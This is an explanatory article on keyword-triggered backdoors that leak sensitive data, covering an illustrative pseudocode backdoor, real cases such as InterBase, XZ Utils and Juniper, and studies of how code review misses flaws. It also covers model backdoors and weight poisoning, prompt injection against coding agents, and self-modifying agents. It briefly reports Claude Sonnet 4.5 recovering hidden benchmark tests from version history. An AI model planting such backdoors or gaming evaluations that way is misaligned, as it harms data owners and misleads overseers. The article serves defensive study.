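# Keyword-triggered backdoors in generated software that return sensitive data

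## What a keyword-triggered backdoor is

A software backdoor is hidden behaviour in a program that gives someone access the program's rules forbid. The trigger is the input that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what the program then does. When the trigger is a keyword, including a particular word in a request makes the program return sensitive data to someone who has no right to see it. Requests without the word get the correct response, so people using the program normally don't notice the backdoor.

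A keyword-triggered backdoor is concealed code that reacts to a special input and lets the sender bypass the normal security checks. For example, a clinic's record handler (the part of a program that receives a request and produces the response) might return only record 17 when asked for it, but return every record the clinic holds if the request also carries the setting "mode=export", whoever sent it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) used a handler of this design to test whether rigged practice tasks could teach an AI system to write such code. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this kind of backdoor under the older name "trapdoor".

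Sensitive data is data that a program should release only to certain people. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that open other systems, so leaking them also endangers those systems. Personal records include medical, payroll and contact details. Configuration consists of the settings a program runs on, such as the addresses of internal databases, and often contains credentials.

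Whether a response leaks data depends on a rule about who may see that data. A patient, for example, may read her own file but nobody else's. That rule is often written in a policy document or in another part of the program, away from the line that returns the data.

### The parts of a backdoor

Zdziarski complained in *Backdoor* (2016) that the computing community had gone decades without an agreed definition of the word and relied on recognising a backdoor on sight. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), defined it strictly as an intentional construct inside a system that compromises the system's expected security by opening up functions or information otherwise reserved for privileged users.

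They divide every backdoor into four components and argue that it stops working if any one is missing. The input source is where the deciding value comes from, such as a network connection, a keyboard or the system clock. The trigger is the check on that value, though in looser usage the word also covers the value itself, here the keyword. The payload is whatever takes the program from the successful check to the privileged state, in which the user has something the rules deny them. In the clinic's program, the input source is the network request, the trigger is the comparison of the mode setting with "export", and the payload is the line that copies all the records into the response. The privileged state is the requester's possession of the whole file.

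### Four things that look alike

Suppose an outside contractor adds the export branch so that he can collect patient files later. That is a deliberate backdoor.

An accidental vulnerability can have the same effect as a backdoor without anyone intending it. For example, a programmer might write a legitimate export function for the clinic's managers but forget to check that the person using it is a manager. An attacker who finds this mistake can exploit it as easily as a deliberate backdoor.

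A forgotten debugging shortcut can work like a keyword-triggered backdoor. A programmer adds a keyword that prints every record during testing, intends to remove it, and forgets to do so before shipping the program. Programmers call such an input a "magic string", meaning a value that activates hidden functionality and that its author assumes no outsider will send. That assumption can be wrong. In 1999, hackers showed that the password "eh" opened any Hotmail webmail account. MITRE gives a hardware example. A device's designer leaves undocumented access features in the start-up code for use in failure analysis, and attackers copy the code off the device, work out how the features operate, and use them to read and write the device's memory.

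An administrator function may also return every record. It differs from a backdoor in that the manual describes it, the program checks that the requester is an administrator, and the clinic knows the function exists.

Thomas and Francillon separate most of these cases by comparing four views of the same program. They model each view as a finite state machine, which is a list of the conditions a program can be in and the rules for moving between them. The four machines represent the program as its developer understands it, as it really runs, as its user expects it to be, and as an analyst reconstructs it by taking it apart. A backdoor is behaviour that the developer knows about and the user does not.

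| Construct | Does the developer know of it? | Is it in the running program? | Does the user expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Nobody can say for certain | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |
| Standard privileged access, such as a documented administrator function | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A forgotten shortcut has no row of its own. It counts as an intentional backdoor because its developer knew about it when writing it and the user never did. Thomas and Francillon seem to accept this result. They note that manufacturers often explain a backdoor as left-over "debug" functionality, and they reject this as an excuse. MITRE's entry on hidden functionality, reproduced in Cybersecurity Help's *CWE-912*, also does not distinguish by motive. It groups malicious code, concealed games and hard-coded maintenance accounts together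 because each gives an attacker something extra to target. A separate MITRE entry covers code that appears to be malicious.

### Why the code alone may not settle intent

Thomas and Francillon distinguish intentional backdoors from deniable ones by how the program gets from the trigger to the payload. In some programs, an ordinary statement leads to the payload, such as "if the username is this one, skip the password". Someone must have written that path, and Thomas and Francillon regard such cases as unambiguous. In other programs, only a bug leads to the payload. The standard example is a buffer overflow, in which input too long for the memory set aside for it spills into neighbouring memory and can send the program somewhere that no line of code would send it. They concede that a planted bug is technically indistinguishable from an accidental one.

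The researchers analysed eleven real-world backdoors and hold the makers accountable for all of them, because each had an explicit path. Their only deniable case came from the research literature, where Andriesse and Bos had modified the web server Nginx so that a malformed request triggered what looked like a memory error.

By this criterion the clinic's export branch is intentional, because a plain comparison leads straight to the data. But the criterion only establishes that somebody wrote the branch, not why. The same two lines could have been written by a contractor who wanted the files, a tester who forgot to delete test code, or a programmer who built an export function and left out the permission check. In the last case the path is explicit but the flaw is accidental, and the classification has no obvious place for that combination.

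In one of the eleven cases, a Western Digital network storage device treated a visitor as an administrator if the visitor's browser sent a cookie (a small piece of stored data sent with each request) with "isAdmin" set to 1. The path is explicit, and Thomas and Francillon count it as a backdoor, but a careless programmer might also have written it after deciding to let the browser report who had logged in. The rule is most convincing for a secret built-in password, which has almost no innocent explanation, and least convincing for a word like "export", which ordinary programs use for legitimate features.

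Investigators therefore look outside the code. Version-control logs, which record each change to a program and who made it, can show when a branch appeared in the code and who added it. In 2003 someone slipped a two-line change into the source of the Linux kernel. It looked like a check for administrator rights, but it used one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so it granted those rights instead. The change could pass for a typing error. Thomas and Francillon cite it as an attempt that the logs could expose. Where only the finished program is available, they suggest comparing successive versions and asking whether the change had a legitimate reason. They admit that these methods rely on human judgement and do not prove intent.

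Zdziarski avoids some of the trouble by defining intent by what the maker disclosed. He considers a mechanism a backdoor if it subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner, runs without the owner's consent, and is controlled by someone the owner does not know about. A manual or contract can often show whether these conditions hold when the code cannot. The drawback is that the definition covers more cases, such as an undocumented maintenance password on a router, which breaks the understanding between maker and owner even if the maker only wanted to do repairs. The definition excludes ordinary vulnerabilities because the owner consented to the mechanism that an attacker later compromised.

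The motive behind the branch has little effect on how to repair the clinic's program, since the branch has to be removed or given a permission check either way. The motive matters more in deciding what to inspect next. If the branch is a forgotten shortcut, that is a reason to look for others, but if it was planted deliberately, there is reason to distrust everything else from the same source.

### Software backdoors and model backdoors

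AI researchers also use "backdoor" to mean a model backdoor, which is a trained-in tendency of an AI model to misbehave when a trigger appears in the model's own input. For example, a model might write sound login code unless the prompt mentions a particular project name, in which case it leaves out the password check.

The two differ in where the trigger goes. The clinic's keyword goes to the finished program, so anyone who can send the program a request can use it. The project name goes to the model, perhaps months before anyone runs the resulting code. A reviewer can in principle read a software backdoor in the program's code, but a model backdoor is in the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and no readable line in them corresponds to the bad behaviour.

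A model backdoor and a software backdoor can occur together, when the model backdoor makes the model write a software backdoor. There are then two triggers, which may come from different people. A developer innocently types the project name, and an attacker later sends the keyword. Either kind of backdoor can also exist without the other. Roesner and Kohno left the AI models in their experiments unaltered, and some of their systems still learned to write insecure code.

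### Coding agents and the ways in

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps. Claude Code and Codex are well-known examples. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the prompts, tools and ordinary code that turn the model into an agent. The scaffold supplies the model's instructions, lets it open files and run programs, and returns the results to it. Adding a line to the scaffold's standing instructions can change what the agent writes without changing the model.

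Developers measure coding agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with tests that score the agent's solutions. Each task in Roesner and Kohno's benchmarks had a plain-language description, an unfinished function for the agent to complete, a reference solution and a set of hidden tests. The agent should not be able to see the hidden tests while it works, because it could write code to fit them. The evaluator runs them on the agent's code afterwards. In early trials, Roesner and Kohno saw the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 do something close to this when it recovered the tests and the reference solution from a project's version history, where the benchmark software had left them by mistake.

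A held-out task is one the agent did not see while it was improving, so it tests what the agent has carried over to new work. Roesner and Kohno typically gave an agent ten such tasks, three times each, and counted how many of the thirty solutions contained the flaw. They worded the tasks neutrally, without hinting at the flaw.

When a coding agent has written the export branch, the version history may lead no further than the agent. The developer's knowledge, on which Thomas and Francillon's definition turns, then has to be sought among the people who shaped what the agent did, and the person who ran it may have known nothing. (Device makers have long been in a similar position when they ship third-party software with a backdoor they are unaware of.)

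The simplest way for a keyword-triggered backdoor to get into generated software is through a user's request. A dishonest employee can ask for code that returns sensitive data when it receives a keyword. An employee can also ask in good faith for "an export option" without saying who may use it, and get a function with no permission check.

A coding agent reads project files, documentation and the output of third-party tools. An attacker who can write to any of these can also plant instructions there, which the agent may take for commands. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Roesner and Kohno point out that such attacks work only while the malicious text is present, unless the agent copies it into the notes it keeps between sessions.

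A change to the agent's scaffold, such as its prompts or tools, lasts longer. Someone with access to the scaffold can change it directly. A self-modifying agent, which rewrites its own scaffold after seeing how it scored on tasks, can also make the change itself if the tasks reward insecure code. Roesner and Kohno tested the self-modifying case and found the keyword backdoor much harder to instil than a disabled security check on web connections.

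The remaining way to introduce a backdoor is through the model's weights. An attacker who tampers with the weights directly, or who adds poisoned examples to the model's training data, can affect every agent built on that model, even if the agent's scaffold is clean and its user asks for nothing unusual.

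## How the backdoor works inside a program

Suppose a small library's website has a staff directory where a visitor types a name and gets that person's job title and phone extension. The program behind the page also holds salaries and home addresses, because the payroll clerk uses the same records. The pseudocode below shows the lookup with a backdoor. The people and their details are invented.

```
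STAFF = {
  "Ines Okafor": { title: "Librarian", phone: "ext. 12",
                   salary: 31000, address: "4 Mill Lane" },
  "Tom Reyes":   { title: "Archivist", phone: "ext. 15",
                   salary: 29500, address: "9 Quay Street" }
}

function lookup(name):
    if name == "bluebird":
        return STAFF
    if name is not in STAFF:
        return "No such person"
    return the title and phone from STAFF[name]
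```

The first two lines of the function are the backdoor. Without them, the rest would be a correct directory. The clinic's program took its keyword in a separate "mode" setting, but this one takes it in the name box, so a request with the keyword has the same form as any other.

### One request in four steps

First, the visitor types "bluebird" and presses the search button. The web server passes the text to the function as a name, just as it would a real surname.

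The function then checks whether the text matches the fixed string, as it does for this visitor. For almost all other visitors it doesn't match, and the program goes on to look for the name in the directory.

The function then reads the protected data. It already has access, because the same variable holds both the salaries and the job titles. Normally the function selects only two fields from that variable, but the backdoor's path selects all of them.

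Last, the web server turns whatever the function returned into an ordinary response and sends it to the visitor. The same code does this for both paths.

Other requests get the replies they would have got anyway:

| Name typed | Reply without the backdoor | Reply with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Okafor | Librarian, ext. 12 | Librarian, ext. 12 |
| Tom Reyes | Archivist, ext. 15 | Archivist, ext. 15 |
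| Anna Bell | No such person | No such person |
| blue bird | No such person | No such person |
| bluebird | No such person | Both full records, with salaries and addresses |

The function with the backdoor returns the same output as the correct function for every name except "bluebird".

The steps nearly match the four components that Thomas and Francillon require of a backdoor, except that their last component, the privileged state, is a condition rather than an action. Here, the condition is that the visitor has the salaries. In their formal model, an ordinary state of the program must lead to the trigger, a successful check must lead to the start of the payload, and the payload must end in a privileged state. The program may then stop or continue. The directory continues because it still has to send the reply.

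### What each step needs

The backdoor works only if the keyword reaches the comparison unchanged. If the web page offered a drop-down list of staff, and the server rejected any name not on the list before calling the function, "bluebird" would never reach the comparison. The branch would still be in the code, but nobody could use it through that page.

A simple backdoor has to store its keyword in the program so that it can compare input with the keyword. Anyone who can read the program can learn the keyword and use it, not just the person who planted the backdoor.

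The function can return protected data only if it already has access to that data. The visitor doesn't need an account on the library's database, because the program reads the database with its own access. If the directory program could read only job titles and extensions, the same two lines would return nothing else. The amount of data the backdoor can expose therefore depends largely on how much access somebody gave the program before the backdoor existed.

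The authorisation check, which decides whether a requester may see the data, must also be missing or ineffective on the backdoor's path. The directory function has no such check because the page is public, and the salaries stay private only because the function's last line leaves them out.

When a program does have a check, a backdoor can get past it in several ways. The branch may return its answer before the program reaches the check, or it may let the check run and then change the result. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on sudo, a Unix tool that lets a permitted user run a command as another user. The modified version calls the genuine password check and stores the result, then changes it to "success" if the password equals a fixed string. The check itself may also accept the secret. *Automatic Uncovering of Hidden Behaviors From Input Validation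 in Mobile Apps* (Zhao, Zuo and colleagues) describes a file-encryption app with more than 500,000 installations that accepts either of two values, one of which is a master password written into the app.

An access check can also cover too little even when there is no trigger. One of the handlers that Roesner and Kohno wrote for their experiments checks once that the user may use the system, then returns every record requested. The correct version also checks each restricted record and omits it unless the user has clearance for it. The faulty handler exposes restricted records to any approved user who asks for them by number, which is a case of broken access control. The library's backdoor has the same gap in authorisation, but only a visitor who knows the keyword can exploit it.

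The backdoor can leak the extra data only if the program's reply can include it. If the web page had a fixed layout with one space for a title and one for an extension, the visitor would see only those two fields even if the function returned the whole directory. Services that send structured lists to other programs are more exposed, because they usually pass on whatever the function returns.

### Why no outside connection appears

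The library's backdoor returns the data as the answer to the attacker's question, using the connection the attacker opened to ask it. Other programs that steal files often send them to a server the attacker controls, which creates a new connection to an unfamiliar address that a firewall can block or record. The backdoor's traffic looks like a visitor using the directory to equipment that only monitors where traffic goes.

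Using the backdoor still leaves some traces. The reply is longer than usual, but the difference is tiny with two employees and becomes easy to notice only when the store holds thousands of records. If the server logs the names that visitors type, the word "bluebird" appears in the log alongside misspelt surnames and other failed searches.

The program may also make no unusual system calls, which are the requests programs send to the operating system to open files, send data or start other programs. Kokkonis and colleagues report that every backdoor in their collection caused a different set of system calls when triggered, and they argue that a backdoor cannot meaningfully affect its surroundings without doing so. The library's backdoor seems to be an exception, because the directory is already in memory and the program sends the full records with the same kind of call it uses to send a phone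 extension. A backdoor that starts a command shell does make different calls, so the choice of detection method depends partly on what the backdoor does.

### Five published cases

Most documented backdoors are about as simple as the library's. Thomas and Francillon note that they are generally triggered by a fixed value, such as a username and password written into the program. The five cases below fit that description but differ in what someone with the secret could obtain. The vendors or maintainers have released fixes for them.

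| Case | Trigger | Payload | How it came to light | Data or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borland InterBase, a database server (2001) | A fixed username and password | Access to the databases on the server | Programmers found it in the source code after Borland had published the code | Data, with the power to change it |
| ProFTPD, a file server (2010) | A secret command | A command shell with full control of the machine | The project learned that an intruder had replaced its official download | Control |
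| vsftpd, a file server (2011) | A username containing a certain pair of characters | A command shell with full control of the machine | Somebody alerted the author to a tampered download | Control |
| Router service on TCP port 32764 (2014) | A network message containing a specific value | The router's stored configuration, along with other functions | A router's owner took its software apart | Data first, then control |
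| PHP source repository (2021) | A secret value in one field of a web request | Execution of code sent with the request | Developers noticed the change in the repository | Control |

InterBase and the router service most resemble the library's directory. InterBase's built-in account opened a normal database session, so the data came back as ordinary query results. The user could also alter the data, which the directory's backdoor doesn't allow. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a work on backdoored compilers, cites a ZDNet report from 11 January 2001 on the account's discovery.

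The router service listened on a TCP port (a numbered network channel) that the owner had no reason to know about. It answered a correctly formed message with the router's settings, including the administrator's password. An attacker could then log in through the normal administration page. A backdoor that only reads data can therefore give an attacker control if that data includes credentials. This service could do more than read. Kokkonis and colleagues list a Linksys router program that appears to be the same one, and they summarise its effect as reading and writing memory.

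The backdoors in the two file servers gave the attacker direct control. When Kokkonis and colleagues triggered the ProFTPD backdoor, they saw the program create a new process, give it the identity of root (the Unix account with unlimited rights), and start a command shell in it, which a file server has no reason to do. The vsftpd backdoor opened its shell on a separate network port, so an administrator who listed the machine's open ports while it was active could have seen the unexpected port. The library's backdoor neither starts a root shell nor opens a separate port.

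Intruders added a backdoor to the source repository of PHP, the language in which much of the web's server software is written. The secret value and the code to run arrived in the same field. The intruders made the change under the names of two PHP maintainers and described it as a typo fix. Developers removed it before it reached a release. If it had stayed, the attacker's code would have run with the web server's permissions, which on most sites include reading the site's database.

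An attacker who controls a machine can usually get its data too. With a root shell, they can read every file, but they have to search for the valuable ones, and each command may leave a trace. A backdoor that returns data gives an attacker much less power, but it delivers the data in a single reply.

Published examples of backdoors that only return data are hard to find. Kokkonis and colleagues collected seventeen backdoors to test their detection tool, seven authentic and ten that they or a colleague had planted in real programs. Judging by the one-line descriptions, only two mainly read data: the Linksys service and a planted backdoor that reads files through the programming language Lua. Most of the others run commands, open a shell or bypass a login.

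That is weak evidence about how often each kind occurs. The researchers investigated fifteen reports of real backdoors and could use seven. They couldn't obtain samples for four, and two more depended on missing libraries and hardware. They left out XZ Utils because their method doesn't work on its cryptography, and they dropped a reported backdoor in a Trendnet device because its hard-coded credentials turned out to be harmless. Dramatic payloads may also be overrepresented, since a root shell attracts more attention than a long reply. No published case in either group matches the library's directory exactly. The closest is the export-mode handler from Roesner and Kohno's experiments.

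### XZ Utils and the private key

In all five cases, anyone who learned the secret could use the backdoor. That wasn't true of the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include.

In February 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan added hidden code to the XZ library after spending more than two years gaining its maintainers' trust. On some Linux systems, the program that handles logins over SSH (a standard method of secure remote access) loaded this library, and the hidden code changed how the program behaved. The holder of a particular private key could then run commands on the machine over the internet.

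The trigger relied on a digital signature, which uses two mathematically linked keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key checks them but can't feasibly be used to make one. The attacker signed a request with the private key. The hidden code contained only the public key and acted only if the signature was valid. An analyst who understood every step of the code and copied out the public key still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

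By contrast, anyone who reads the library's source code can immediately use its keyword, "bluebird". When a backdoor with a fixed keyword becomes public, people running the affected software have to fix their systems before strangers start trying the word. Publishing the XZ code did not let strangers use that backdoor, because it required a private key. Whoever held the key could still use the backdoor on any machine that had not reverted to a safe version.

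The signature also blocks a search by trial and error. Kokkonis and colleagues left XZ out of their tests because their tool relies on fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for unusual behaviour. Modern fuzzers are fairly good at working out a fixed string from the comparisons a program makes, but they would have to break the cryptography to trigger the XZ backdoor.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ backdoor through its side effects. He was investigating why SSH connections on a test version of Debian Linux used so much processor time, and he had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both to XZ and reported the backdoor in late March 2024, before the affected versions had spread widely to production systems. By contrast, the library's backdoor adds only one string comparison to each request, and nobody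 would notice the delay.

### How common hidden inputs are

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues published the largest attempt to count ordinary programs that respond to inputs their users don't know about. They built a tool called InputScope and ran it on 150,000 Android apps: the 100,000 most-installed free apps on Google Play in April 2019, the top 20,000 from the Chinese store Baidu Market, and 30,000 pre-installed on Samsung phones.

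InputScope examines an app's code without running it. It first uses taint analysis, which traces where data from a given source can end up, to find each place where the app compares text typed into an input box with another value. It then works backwards from each comparison to find that value. If the app assembles the value from pieces, the tool repeats the assembly. If the value comes from a remote server, the tool records this but cannot recover the value. It discards any text that the app shows on screen, such as a hint in the input box, because users already know it.

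Many of the remaining comparisons with values the user cannot see are harmless. A program that compares a password with "123456" may be rejecting a weak password at registration or accepting a master password at login. InputScope tries to separate such cases by counting how many values the app compares the input with and how many different actions can follow.

| Type of hidden input | Pattern in the code | Apps | Example |
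|---|---|---|---|
| Secret access key | One comparison with a fixed string, which unlocks one action | 7,584 | A code that resets the password of a screen lock |
| Master password | Several accepted values from different places, one of them fixed in the app, all with the same result | 501 | A password that opens any user's locked diary |
| Secret commands | Several fixed strings, each with its own action | 6,013 | A phrase that turns on an education app's test mode |

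In total, the tool flagged 12,706 apps, or 8.47 per cent of the sample. The three rows add up to more than that because some apps contain more than one type. Pre-installed apps had the highest rate at 15.96 per cent, compared with 6.86 per cent on Google Play and 5.32 per cent on Baidu Market. (The tool also found 4,028 apps with hidden lists of forbidden words, but a list that blocks input is not a backdoor.)

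Zhao and colleagues checked 70 popular apps by hand and reported that the tool was 87.14 per cent accurate, with eight false alarms and one hidden input of the wrong type. That figure probably slightly overstates its accuracy for backdoors. The 70 seem to be the apps in the paper's case studies, of which 20 concerned lists of forbidden words. All eight false alarms were among the other 50, so about 84 per cent of the backdoor findings were correct. In three of the eight, the app could never reach the hidden action because the conditions leading to it contradicted each other. In the other five, the action was harmless, such as a concealed joke or a shortcut to a normal function. The 70 apps were among the most popular of those flagged, so the error rate may be different for the rest.

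The tool also misses some checks because it does not analyse code compiled to run directly on the phone's processor, web pages embedded in an app, text comparisons that developers wrote themselves, or checks that an app performs through a database query. It analyses only the app, so if the library offered its directory as a phone app but kept the lookup function on its server, InputScope would not detect the comparison with "bluebird".

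Some of the confirmed cases exposed private information. In an app for protecting lost phones, with more than ten million installations, a master password opened the private apps that the owner had locked remotely. The diary app displayed "wrong password" and unlocked the diary anyway. Many others did not involve anyone's data. A translation app, for instance, removed its advertisements, normally a $12.99 purchase, when the user entered a secret key as the text to translate. Therefore, not all of the 12,706 apps return sensitive data in response to a keyword, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many do.

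The count is even weaker evidence of intent. Debugging was the most common use of the secret commands the researchers examined, and they blame many of the findings on developers who left test code in a finished app or assumed that nobody would take the app apart. Their tool detects a comparison, a fixed value and an action, and they leave inferring what the developers intended to future work. The study shows that hidden inputs were common in ordinary software before coding agents wrote much of it. An agent that learns from existing code may well have seen many of them.

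## Why casual review misses it

Most software teams use code review, in which a second developer reads each change before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer usually sees the added and removed lines with a little of the surrounding code. A reviewer in a hurry mostly checks whether the code works and whether colleagues will be able to maintain it, and a program with a keyword-triggered backdoor can pass both checks.

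### What the reader sees and what to ask

The backdoor in the library's directory is two lines long. Someone skimming a change of several hundred lines may hardly look at them, although a single return statement can release all the data the program holds. The reviewer can ask which part of the task needs each condition, however short. Looking up a colleague's phone extension, for example, doesn't require a comparison with "bluebird".

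Reviewers tend to notice a new library, a network connection or a system command, but the branch uses none of these. It is more useful to ask what data can leave the program through each line, because the branch's return line can expose everyone's salary and home address.

Ordinary programs also contain many special cases. A lookup might treat an empty name differently, or accept "all" as a request for the full list of job titles. A reviewer who sees one more fixed value can easily invent a reason for it, especially if the word is as ordinary as "export". If the reviewer instead asks who would send that value and where that is written down, a colleague can check the answer, because a real export option has users who know about it.

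The requested feature also works. A reviewer who looks up Ines Okafor in the directory gets the right extension and may start to trust the rest of the code. But that test only shows how the code handles the names the reviewer typed. Asking what the function does that nobody requested directs attention to the lines the feature doesn't need.

The missing permission check is probably the hardest to notice, because a reviewer has to know that it should be there. The reviewer may also assume that another part of the program has already checked the requester. To find out who is allowed to reach the line that returns the data, the reviewer follows the request backwards from that line to the place where the program identified the requester. If the path leads to a public web page with no check on the way, anyone can reach that line.

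Few reviewers have time to check every line this way. The lines that return stored data are a sensible place to start, since this kind of backdoor has to use one of them.

### The Juniper password

ScreenOS is the operating system of Juniper Networks' NetScreen firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a company's network. In December 2015, Juniper disclosed in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®* (Worrall, 2015) that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in the system. Part of it let an attacker take administrative control of a firewall, and a separate flaw let an eavesdropper decrypt private connections.

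The administrative backdoor was a fixed password that worked with any username. According to *CVE-2015-7755* (2015), an analysis by the security company Rapid7, the password looked like a debugging format string, which is a template for a diagnostic message with placeholders for details such as a user's name. ScreenOS contained many genuine format strings, and Rapid7 presumed that whoever chose the password wanted readers to mistake it for one of them.

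The backdoor password in ScreenOS looked like an ordinary format string. A program normally passes a format string to a function that fills in the placeholders and prints or records the message, but ScreenOS passed this one to a function that compares two pieces of text, in the code that checks administrators' logins. A reader who checked how the program used the string could have told it apart from the real templates.

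The password seems to have gone unnoticed for about two years. Rapid7 could not find it in the older releases it examined and concluded that somebody had added it to a release from late 2013. Juniper then confirmed that only four releases contained it. Worrall credited the internal review with the discovery but did not explain what prompted that review.

Outsiders needed far less time once they knew that a backdoor existed. An employee of the security company Fox-IT reported finding the password in six hours. Rapid7 checked an affected release against Juniper's repaired version of it, which differed very little, and found a text comparison that the repaired version lacked. Anyone who reviewed the original code had no warning and no clean copy to compare it with.

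### InterBase before and after its source was open

The built-in account in InterBase, Borland's database server, lasted much longer. Schneier (2001), in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons*, explains why it existed. Version 4 introduced access control and stored account names and passwords in a database of its own. The program had to open that database to check a login, but it needed a login before it could open any database. Borland's engineers solved this by writing a username and password into the program.

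CERT/CC's *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001), an advisory from a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, confirms that Borland's own maintainers added the account. It also quotes the Firebird project, which was developing its own version of InterBase, as saying that every version shipped since 1994 was affected. But a security alert quoted by jpluimers (2025), in *25 years ago, around this period, the InterBase 6 / Firebird 1*, puts the account's creation at about 1992. Even if the 1994 date is right, customers went about six years without learning of the account.

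Borland's engineers knew about the account, however. Starkey (2001), in *The Borland Back Door*, a message by InterBase's original creator, says that they used it for other purposes while developing version 6. They had a reason for the code, so reading it again would not have alarmed them. The account solved a real problem inside the program, but nothing restricted it to that purpose. Anyone who could reach the server over the network and knew the two words could use it. Reviewers would have noticed this if they had asked who was allowed to reach the code, and not only why it was there.

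A careful comment can make a reviewer comfortable with code that should never have shipped. A second function, discovered at the same time, was documented even more thoroughly. It could delete the database file while the server was running. Borland's testing department had asked for it in 1994, and the engineer who wrote it described what it did, noted that no customer should ever learn of it, and signed and dated the code.

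Borland published the source code in July 2000. Shankland (2001) reported in *Security hole found in Borland database* that a Firebird programmer named Frank Schlottmann-Gödde came across the account on 18 December. Starkey says Schlottmann-Gödde "stumbled into the code". Opening the source made the discovery possible, but it took about five months. Starkey reckoned that any programmer who knew only that a backdoor existed could find it in the source in about five minutes. Schneier concluded that publishing source code lets more people examine it but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the flaws.

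In both cases, someone eventually found the backdoor by reading the code, so these cases are not evidence that review is useless. They also can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because nobody has recorded the backdoors that every reader missed.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Experiments can directly measure what reviewers miss, because the researchers know which flaws the code contains. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers knew they were looking for security problems, but none found all seven. More experience did not guarantee a more accurate review.

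In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested reviewers who did not know the study was about security. The 146 participants, 105 with at least three years of professional programming experience, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each version of the change contained one of two flaws, both caused by unchecked input.

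One version had an SQL injection flaw. The program pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so carefully worded text could alter the command. This is a familiar textbook flaw, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65 per cent) found it. The other version accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which gave the user an undeserved benefit. Only 14 of 66 reviewers (21 per cent) found that flaw.

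The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw. The remaining 60 people never found the vulnerability. Some of those who missed the negative-number flaw had found an ordinary bug in the same code and took that to be the vulnerability.

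A keyword branch is probably more like the negative number than the SQL injection, because it matches no textbook pattern and the reviewer has to imagine someone sending an input that the feature has no use for. If so, a general warning to look for vulnerabilities would help less than the SQL injection result suggests.

The experiment closest to this subject involved a leak of personal data. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line change that registers users for a web service. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. The change also protected stored passwords with MD5, which has been known for years to be weak. The researchers assigned participants to four groups with different instructions.

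| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The one uninstructed reviewer who found the leak worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Others in that group said they had focused on things like the code's structure and readability. One participant who missed the MD5 problem assumed there would be a separate security assessment, and another expected that the method could be changed elsewhere in the software. A reviewer can excuse a missing permission check by making similar assumptions about the rest of the system.

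Asking for a security review takes almost no effort and made a large difference. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds, not percentages. More than half of the instructed reviewers still missed the leak. Those who spent longer reviewing were more likely to find it, and those with longer interruptions were less likely.

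Neither checklist added a significant improvement, even though the short one contained only items relevant to the change. The questions suggested above are also a checklist, so their benefit may be limited too. They may help mainly by getting a reviewer to think about access at all, and a reviewer who ticks them off without following the request through the program will gain little.

Participants in the two online experiments were volunteers reading unfamiliar code. In the 2022 experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the link did not finish. Colleagues reviewing their own team's code would know it better, but they would also have other work to do, and nobody would be studying their performance.

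All three experiments used flaws of the kind programmers introduce by accident. In the 2022 experiment the researchers inserted the flaws themselves, but they chose common ones that a reviewer could be expected to recognise. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the reviewer to miss it, so detection rates for planted code may well be lower. But a reviewer can challenge a keyword branch simply because the feature doesn't need it, which isn't true of a line with an SQL injection flaw, and this could make the backdoor easier to detect. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, so 46 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a security-minded reviewer will find a backdoor.

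### When agents write most of the changes

Coding agents give reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers submit for review before adding them to the main program.

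By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure, counting only the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. By then, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, as automated AI review spread from about 19 to 84 per cent. Since the total had tripled, the number that no person reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold.

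He et al. also found that the share of pull requests with a human-written review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code and found nothing that needed one, but the approval doesn't show what the reviewer checked.

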